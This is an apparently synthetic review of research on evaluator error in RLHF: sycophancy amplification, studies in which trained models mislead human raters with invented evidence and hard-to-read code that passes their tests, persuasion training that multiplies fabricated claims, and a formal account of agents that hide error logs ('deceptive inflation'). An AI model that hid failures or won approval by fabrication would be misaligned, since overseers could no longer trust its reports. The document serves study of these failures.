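# When a Clear Explanation Raises a Rating: Informing Evaluators or Inducing Their Errors

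## What an evaluator error is and when a model causes it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model using people's opinions of its answers. People compare or score the answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write down in advance what makes an answer good but expect people to recognise a good one. In many projects, a second AI model rates the answers instead. Either way, the result depends on a judge who can be wrong, and mistakes are more likely when the answer is a long proof, a large program or a summary of documents that the judge has no time to read.

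Training favours whatever earns a high rating, so a model can raise its ratings without getting better at the task, for example by explaining its answers differently. A clear explanation raises the rating of a correct answer by helping the rater see that it is correct, while a fluent explanation can raise the rating of a wrong answer by keeping the rater from noticing the mistake. It is not settled whether the higher rating for the correct answer also counts as a rater error caused by the model, and the answer affects what developers should train models to do.

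### From ratings to a trained model

An evaluator is the person or model whose ratings train another model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks an action in each situation. A language model's actions are its answers, including their wording and layout.

Training usually starts from a model that developers have already tuned on example answers, and it has three steps. First, the evaluator looks at two or more answers to the same question and marks which is best. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes such rankings as common practice, with scores from one to five more often used as extra information. He also points out that the winning answer need not be correct, since all the answers shown may be wrong.

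Next, developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a separate network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers need it because human ratings cost too much to collect for every answer that training produces. The usual method, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). An answer that scores one point higher than another would then win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher would win about 88%. Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

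The last step is optimisation, in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the policy can change.

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the evaluator with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Much of the controlled evidence on rating errors comes from such tasks, where researchers know which answers were right.

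### What the rating is supposed to track

Suppose a policy writes a proof and an evaluator rates it. The proof's true quality is whether it establishes the theorem, fails to, or has a gap that a competent reader could repair. The full-information judgement is the rating the evaluator would give with all the relevant facts, enough time and the skill to use them. The actual rating is the one the evaluator gives, perhaps after three minutes.

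For a proof, true quality and the full-information judgement should be nearly the same. For a poem or a summary of a political dispute, they may differ, and some people would deny that such works have a true quality beyond what well-informed readers would say of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, similarly distinguish an "oracle reward", which is what developers actually want, from the human rating and from the automatic score that stands in for the human rating during training. In their question-answering task, three to five people with no time limit had set the correct answer to each question about a long passage, while the study's evaluators had three minutes. The oracle in that task is therefore also a human judgement, used as a proxy for true quality, though it is hard to see what else the researchers could have used.

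Their distinction also separates two failures that people tend to confuse. When a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model, a person who reads the answer may notice that it is bad and reject it. That check fails if the answer also misleads the evaluator, and the evaluator's error is the one this report examines.

A rating can be higher or lower than it would be if the evaluator had full information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines these errors as overestimation and underestimation error.

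### Noise, and errors that a policy can cause

Evaluators make many mistakes that the policy does not cause. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers, then on some trials showed them the answer they had turned down as though they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some justified the answer they had rejected. Anyone who builds a training set from such judgements has to expect mislabelled pairs.

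Random evaluator mistakes slow learning but don't necessarily misdirect it. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate) and *b* the share of correct answers it rejects. If its mistakes are random, a correct answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. Training compares answers with one another, so only this difference matters. A smaller difference slows learning, but the model still moves towards correct answers as long as the difference is above zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this result in general form in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks.

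Now suppose the evaluator accepts 20% of terse wrong answers and 60% of fluent ones (invented figures, for illustration). Fluency alone then raises a wrong answer's average rating by 0.4 points, and the policy controls how fluent its answers are. An induced evaluator error is a mistaken rating caused by what the policy does, which distinguishes it from noise. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for automatic checkers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Once we know whether an answer is correct, noise does not depend on the question or the answer, while a systematic error does. A policy can therefore learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but it cannot learn to trigger noise.

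Their experiment shows how much this matters. They trained small language models on sums with several decimal terms and planted faults in the program that checked the results. When the program flipped verdicts at random, training took longer but reached about the same result. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output. The share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage, since a model can open with that word and still do the sum, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

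Wrongful rejections had a different effect. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic, though later than it otherwise would have. All these faults were artificial and the checker was a program, so the numbers do not carry over to human raters. But the mechanism requires only that mistakes depend on something in the answer, and human mistakes often do. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting and agreement with the user's opinions among the traits known to sway raters.

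Optimisation amplifies errors of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised account in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes. If one answer in ten flatters the user's mistaken belief, flattering answers score one point higher, and nothing else differs, then the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 2 and 69% at β = 3. More ratings from the same evaluators would not help, because the extra point reflects their average preference. The formula also implies that a trait the starting model never shows cannot grow, which is why the paper says that optimisation amplifies such biases without creating them.

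They used publicly available reward models to test the prediction on questions to which they had added a user's false belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the false belief outscored answers that corrected it. Drawing more samples and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, but this test needed neither.

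*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which covers systems that rewrite their own instructions with a model as judge, argues that "optimization does not average out evaluator error, it performs gradient ascent on it". In one case it describes, a reversed label made an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes, and the automatic search then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

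The distinction between the two sorts of error is less clear than this may suggest, partly because noise also does harm. Wu found that randomly swapping about 16% of labels halved a reward model's signal for a small network, while a larger one took about 33%. Swaps among the closest comparisons did far more harm than swaps among easy ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% without noise, while another collapsed at 30%.

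Not every consistent error is dangerous. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected the resulting reward model, whereas random labels gradually degraded it. This makes sense for a uniform shift, since a rater who marks every answer a point too high doesn't change their order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress could bias many raters in the same direction for long periods and that averaging would not remove this bias, but they have no data yet. Even then, a policy could exploit the bias only if it favoured answers with a particular trait.

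Models also fail to learn some of the errors they could exploit. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learned only some of the weaker model's mistakes. They explain this by saying that training favours simple rules, so the model does not learn scattered errors but does learn "agree with the user", a simple rule that earns a lot of reward.

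### Two proofs on a ten-point scale

Flattery and stray keywords are easy cases because nobody thinks they should raise a rating. Explanation is a harder case. Suppose an evaluator marks proofs out of ten and cannot follow every step. A correct proof deserves 9, meaning that the evaluator would give it 9 with full information, but the policy writes it tersely and it gets 5. A wrong proof deserves 2, but its terse version gets 4 because the evaluator cannot find the flaw. The policy then learns to explain its proofs.

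| Proof | Deserved | Rating when terse | Error | Rating when explained | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 5 | 4 too low | 8 | 1 too low |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 2 too high | 7 | 5 too high |

The explanations raise both ratings by 3. The error on the correct proof shrinks from 4 to 1, and the error on the wrong proof grows from 2 to 5. The two errors add up to 6 both before and after the explanations, so someone who tracked only the average error would miss both changes. The evaluator rates the correct proof one point higher both times, when it should be 7 points higher. If the policy explained only the wrong proof, the evaluator would rate it above the correct one, 7 to 5.

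The policy caused an error in both rows, though in the first it also stopped the error. The terse correct proof got a 5 because of how the policy wrote it, so the policy caused the missing four points too. Learning to explain a correct proof therefore resembles the case of the model that switched to Chinese. In both cases, the model found a form in which the evaluator would accept correct work.

The training signal contains none of this information. A reward model fitted to these ratings would learn to add three points for an explanation. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models on a similar signal. The models played the prosecutor in games based on old London criminal trials and were rewarded for moving a juror, played by another AI model, towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented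 claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Ordinary logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish it from invented claims. Wen and colleagues found that training with human evaluators raised approval but barely changed correctness.

When a policy raises its rating by explaining an answer, then, has it caused an evaluator error? There are four main answers.

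1. Any gain from presentation is an error, because a rating should depend on the proof alone, and so both three-point rises count.
2. Error is distance from the full-information judgement, so the explanation of the correct proof removed three points of error and the explanation of the wrong one added three.
3. The means of persuasion decides, so an explanation is legitimate if it works by giving the evaluator true and relevant reasons, and illegitimate if it works by invention or pressure, wherever the rating ends up.
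4. The way of explaining must fail for wrong answers, so a style that lifts a wrong proof as far as a correct one misleads the evaluator even on the days when the proof happens to be right.

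## The view that any gain from presentation is an error

The strictest view counts both rating increases in the example of the two proofs as errors, because the explanations didn't change whether either proof was correct. In both cases, the evaluator responded to something other than the proof. The correct proof's new rating is closer to the one it deserves, but on this view that is a coincidence, since the same style of writing raised the wrong proof's rating by as much.

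### Why a rating should ignore the writing

On this view, a rating that rises because the answer reads well is an error even if it ends up at the right number, because it no longer depends on what it is supposed to measure. Similarly, if a thermometer reads five degrees low, someone can make it show the right temperature by warming the bulb in their hand. This doesn't repair the thermometer, since the reading would have risen just as far on a colder day.

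Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that raters know the difference between following an argument and liking its style. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They talked about differences between the stockings instead. In Wu's own experiment with swapped AI answers, the reasons people wrote for choices they had not made were as long as their genuine reasons and took as long to write. One participant had picked a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

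This does not quite prove that raters misreport why they originally chose an answer, and some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. But it casts doubt on one obvious remedy, asking raters whether they were informed or merely charmed, because their replies will be fluent but of unknown value. AI judges have this problem too. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Most objected, but some of them were only checking their own earlier text. When Wu removed the written reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%.

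The remaining argument concerns what training rewards. In the example of the terse proofs, a correct proof gets 5 and a wrong one gets 4. If the policy learns to prove one more theorem in ten, its average rating rises by 0.1. If it learns to explain every proof, right or wrong, its average rises by 3. Training favors the explanations because their gain is thirty times larger, and a developer who watched only the ratings would see rapid progress in a policy that could prove nothing new. If the evaluator always gave the deserved rating, the extra theorems would raise the average by 0.7 and the explanations would not raise it at all.

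Poor ratings can also push a reward model towards surface features that no rater meant to reward. When Wu swapped half of the labels in a training set, so that they carried no information, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Few people defend the view that every gain from presentation is an error, since readers want proofs explained. It is mainly a working assumption among people who evaluate models. Many of them treat assertiveness, length and formatting as confounders, meaning outside factors that distort the link between an answer's quality and its rating.

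### Assertiveness, length and bold type

In an early and influential study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate AI answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific faults, such as factual errors or refusals to answer. Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to spot.

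They then varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the answers contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of fault themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

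Hosking and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which way causation runs in this correlation, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The finding about missed errors is stronger evidence because they had their own count of errors for comparison, though the people who made it knew the hypothesis. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They rightly call this finding preliminary, since the two models differ in much more than RLHF.

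The view is most fully put into practice in "arenas", websites where a user asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer. Some arenas now publish rankings that subtract the effect of style. The usual formula predicts the probability that model A beats model B from the difference between their scores. The adjusted formula adds style terms, making the probability σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f). Here σ converts the sum into a probability, β is a model's score, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in some feature such as the amount of bold type, and γ_f is the weight that best fits the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the β terms, so any advantage the style terms can account for no longer counts in a model's favour.

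Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Among the formatting features, bold type had the strongest link with winning. In an otherwise even contest, a typical difference in bold (one standard deviation) was associated with a winning chance of about 54% instead of 50%. After they added length and several measures of language, this fell to about 53%. The figure was about 54% for varied vocabulary and about 52% for length.

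Small advantages of this kind add up over many votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA applies a simpler adjustment to its public leaderboard by default. On one day in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

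If style only distorted ratings, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with seven benchmarks and found that adjusting for formatting slightly lowered agreement with all seven, although each difference was small enough to be chance. Agreement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after the full adjustment. The comparison is limited evidence because it covers between 10 and 38 models, depending on the benchmark, and leaves out some of the models whose positions changed most. The researchers conclude that style may be a bias, a part of quality, or both, and that finding out would require an experiment that varies formatting while holding the content fixed.

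One of their findings may support the strict view. Bold type had a much weaker link with winning when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. People may rely on formatting when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who vote at once.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

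People who vote on ordinary answers have both good and bad reasons for liking a style. Researchers can remove the good reasons by asking a model to defend a wrong answer. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues did this with 500 commonsense questions in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024). For each question, they picked the second-best answer by hand and told a model to convince the reader that it was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after reading the explanation.

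GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. The rise was real but tiny for two other models, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for ChatGPT. The researchers also weakened the study by choosing wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer is "control", and the model had to argue for "trouble", which is not an absurd answer. A reader who finds "trouble" more plausible after reading a defence of it may not have made much of a mistake.

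Ajwani and colleagues had another model label each explanation with whichever of ten persuasion strategies it used. More than 90% of the explanations for one set of logic questions reframed the question, and more than 60% of those for the commonsense questions selected facts or evidence that favoured the assigned answer. They suspect that models use the same strategies when defending correct answers, though they did not test this. They recommend that a safe explainer use few or none of these strategies, which is close to the strict view applied to explanations.

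In that experiment the model was asked to persuade, whereas *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies training that rewards only satisfaction. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating of 5, a 48% increase over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used four kinds of misleading language more often: empty rhetoric, vague hedges, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These results don't show how much the misleading language raised the ratings, because the answers may also have improved.

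### What happened to evaluators after training

The best-known evidence that ordinary training produces this effect comes from Wen and colleagues, who measured how people's judgement changed as a model was trained to please them. They call the effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately made a model misleading.

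They used two tasks. In QuALITY, the question-answering task mentioned earlier, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). APPS is a set of programming problems, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass. The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even then.

For QuALITY they trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other to votes on a public arena, as a general-purpose reward model would be. For APPS they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close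 to the 0.63 between evaluators.

In the human study that followed, thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged QuALITY answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed careless or overly trusting applicants, and they paid more for correct verdicts. For each task the evaluators judged 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

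| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

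Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. On APPS, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness was not the cause. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model's training.

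On QuALITY, wrong answers became more convincing after training partly because the writing improved. The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments stuck to one side and the invented evidence looked authoritative. One answer about open-access publishing quoted economic statistics that the model had made up, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. A supporter of the strict view can fairly say that the better writing here removed the signs that had helped evaluators recognize wrong answers.

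The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic ran a few tests instead, and the programs now passed those tests. In one pair, the starting model's program was clearly laid out, and an evaluator quickly found the error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. So approval can rise without any gain in clarity. The reward for programs did not depend on readability, and the unclear code seems to have been a by-product that happened to help.

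Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by training a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. The probe had nearly always detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately taught to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

### The dispute over how the models were trained

A group that had planned to build on the work of Wen and colleagues read its code, found problems in the training, and later published a re-analysis. For QuALITY, the reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right, not on whether it fit the story. Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs in an appendix as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but their main text does not discuss the missing passage.

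The policy was not much better off, because the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that they lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. On most questions, then, the policy could not have learned to be right and could raise its reward only by sounding right. When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

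They then reran the arena-vote version, this time giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model and having the policy reason before it answered. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, because the old model could not hold passages of that length. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward rose too, whereas in the original set-up the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

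The repair is less conclusive than these figures suggest. When the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. Something other than the missing passages had therefore contributed to the original pattern, and the critics did not find out whether it was the model or the prompts. They were short of computing time, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they did not test the version with the other reward model. Most important for this report, they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the wrong answers that the repaired model still gives.

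The programming experiment held up better under the criticism. The critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they did not retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The experiment had only ten evaluators, and the test across them barely reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049).

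The original team replied in the same publication that they had built the flaws into the reward on purpose, to imitate supervisors who make mistakes. They argued that a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for a person with a few minutes, who cannot check a long article against every argument, and that earlier studies of oversight had also used judges who could not read the text. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts inputs short. They still consider the deception unintended because they say they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, though they grant that intention is a matter of degree. The critics had already objected to the comparison with earlier studies because judges in those studies had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

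The reply is reasonable about the reward model but weaker about the policy. Withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a hurried rater. Withholding most of it from the policy doesn't correspond to anything about raters, and it makes it impossible on most questions for the policy to earn a higher reward honestly. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence about what happens when only presentation can be improved, but poor evidence about how often this situation arises in ordinary training. The human measurements are not in doubt. People who had the passage in front of them accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers.

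This also weakens the argument about wasted effort. In the repaired run, training could have made the answers more convincing without making them more correct, yet accuracy rose by more than twenty points. How much effort goes into presentation seems to depend on how hard it is to improve the answers themselves and on whether the reward reflects the improvement.

### Correct answers that read badly

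The main objection to the strict view is that evaluators also err when they rate a correct answer too low, and a good explanation may be the only way to correct that error. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. Crowdworkers, however, marked the cautious answers as containing more errors. A rule that forbids the policy to gain anything from its tone would leave that mistake in place.

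Another case comes from a further experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained the models on true correctness, the reward that the strict view recommends, and had evaluators judge 160 questions. Correctness went up, but the evaluators' approval rose only a little or even fell. On QuALITY, the explanations had never earned any reward, so they were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The false positive rate rose far less than in the main experiment, which counts strongly in the view's favour. But the models were right more often without convincing evaluators of it, which would be of limited benefit to an evaluator who has to decide whether to use an answer.

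Their main results also point this way, though the headline figures don't make it obvious. In the first row of the table, wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. If correctness stayed level, evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers after training, by about 5 in every 100 answers judged. In that case, the trained model's arguments were obscuring some of its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

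Presentation can also be evidence about an answer's quality. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count, but the crowdworkers' estimates of those errors hardly changed with complexity, so the raters missed a useful signal. The French votes suggest something similar, though only tentatively, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with a rough keyword method. Code blocks were associated with winning when the user had asked for code and with losing when the user had asked for a piece of writing, which looks more like a preference for suitable formatting than a susceptibility to decoration.

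It is also unclear what an answer without presentation would be. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge AI answers to reasoning questions, some with a planted mistake in the conclusion. People caught an estimated 54% of the mistakes in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Only seven of the fifteen answers were wrong, so each figure rests on a few questions and the margins of error are wide. If the pattern holds, though, the shortest answers mislead people about as badly as the longest, so they are not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of explanations.

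A supporter of the strict view can fairly reply that tone and layout carry evidence only while nobody is optimising them. The starting model's self-contradictions were a useful sign that it was wrong, and a few thousand rounds of training for approval removed them. Hedging that marks real doubt would be just as easy to train away. This is a strong reason to distrust any cue that a policy can produce whether or not its answer is right. But it does not show that every gain from presentation is an error. If it did, the terse correct proof's 5 would be the accurate rating and its 8 the inflated one, even though the proof deserves a 9.

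## The view that error is distance from a fully informed judgement

On the second view, error is the gap between a rating and the judgement the evaluator would make with full information, so better writing can remove error as well as add it. Lang and colleagues make this idea precise for AI agents whose work people see only in part, so their definitions need some adapting before they apply to explanations.

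### Judging work from its log

Their paper describes an agent that does a job in several steps, such as installing software on someone's computer. Each condition the computer can be in is a state, and each state has a reward, a number for how much the evaluator would value that state if they knew about it. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards along a sequence of states. A policy's true value, J, is its average return, since chance can lead the same policy through different sequences.

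The evaluator sees observations, such as lines in a log file, rather than the states themselves, which is called partial observability. Different states can produce the same line or no line at all. After reading the log, the evaluator forms a belief, meaning a probability for each sequence that might have happened. They then compare logs by the average return under that belief, using the same formula for choices as in ordinary RLHF.

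Let O(s) be the log that sequence s produces, and let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the evaluator gives to sequence s′ after reading it. The return as it looks to the evaluator is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all sequences s′. Suppose a log fits two sequences, one worth 1 and one worth −5, and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. Then G_obs is −2, whichever of the two happened.

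The training algorithm assumes that the evaluator judged the sequence itself. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs (plus a constant that doesn't matter), and training searches for the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs. This step requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation.

The two kinds of error follow directly:

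E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) is the overestimation error, and

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)) is the underestimation error.

In the example, the evaluator overestimates by 3 if the sequence worth −5 happened and underestimates by 3 if the other did. Averaging the overestimates and underestimates separately over everything a policy does gives its E⁺ and E⁻. A policy informs the evaluator if it lowers either average relative to a reference policy, and misleads them if it raises either.

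Lang and colleagues then define two undesirable combinations. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy, so that it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy, meaning the evaluator underestimates it less, but also a lower J, meaning the work is worse. They compare this to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly hour with an advisor to explain last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to next steps. The advisor learns more about the work, but the hour is badly used.

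Their main theorem is that, with deterministic observations, RLHF failures in this setting must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Specifically, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show at least one of these when compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero. E⁺ − E⁻ therefore always equals G_obs − G, and averaged over a policy it equals J_obs − J. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. Its E⁺ must then be higher or its E⁻ lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

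Since this is close to pure arithmetic, the theorem does not show how often RLHF selects the wrong policy or how much worse that policy is. It also assumes that evaluators weigh every possibility correctly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not, and expect them to do at least as badly as these idealized evaluators. A different way of choosing would not always help. In one of their examples, the best action usually looks exactly like a worse one but occasionally produces the visibly different result of a third. Whichever observation the evaluator prefers, training selects one of the two worse actions.

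### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. In the first example, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The driver earns 1 point, CUDA earns 10 more, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so suppose a hidden failure loses one point more than a reported one.

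A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, which is worth −5. If the evaluator thinks these equally likely, it values the log at −2. It values a reported failure correctly, at −4, so hiding a failure raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are as follows.

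| Policy | True value (J) | Value as it looks to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, even though this evaluator suspects a hidden failure half the time. RLHF stops favoring that policy only when the evaluator's suspicion rises above 5/6.

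But making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value this correct decision at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. The evaluator now judges the agent's work accurately, but the agent does 3.5 points worse on average than if it had stopped.

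In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in the log. Verbose logging produces a long record that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a success with normal logging is worth 5 points more, a success with verbose logging 4 more, and a failure 1 less. If the installation works half the time, trying it with normal logging is the best choice, with an average gain of 2 points.

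If the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, the log looks worth half a point. The quiet attempt then looks worth −0.25 on average, while the verbose attempt looks worth its true 1.5, so the agent learns to produce records that nobody wants. If the evaluator thinks the chance of success is 90%, the silent log looks worth 4.5 points, and the agent skips NumPy but gets credit for installing it.

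Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on simulated choices for all four cases. The table gives the errors for the policy that RLHF selected.

| Case | Best policy | Policy selected | E⁺ | E⁻ | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion of a hidden failure | Try it, normal logging | Try it, hide errors | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, 10% chance, 90% suspicion | Stop after the driver | Try it, normal logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification |
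| NumPy, 50% chance, 90% trust in a silent log | Try it, normal logging | Skip it | 4.5 | 0 | Both |
| NumPy, 50% chance, 10% trust | Try it, normal logging | Try it, verbose logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification |

In the third row, a quirk in the definitions makes an agent that skips NumPy and says nothing count as overjustifying, even though it has justified nothing. The best policy has a small underestimation error (E⁻) of 0.25, because the evaluator slightly doubts its silent successes. The skipping agent never succeeds, so the evaluator has nothing to underestimate and its E⁻ is lower. Its work is also worse, so it meets the definition.

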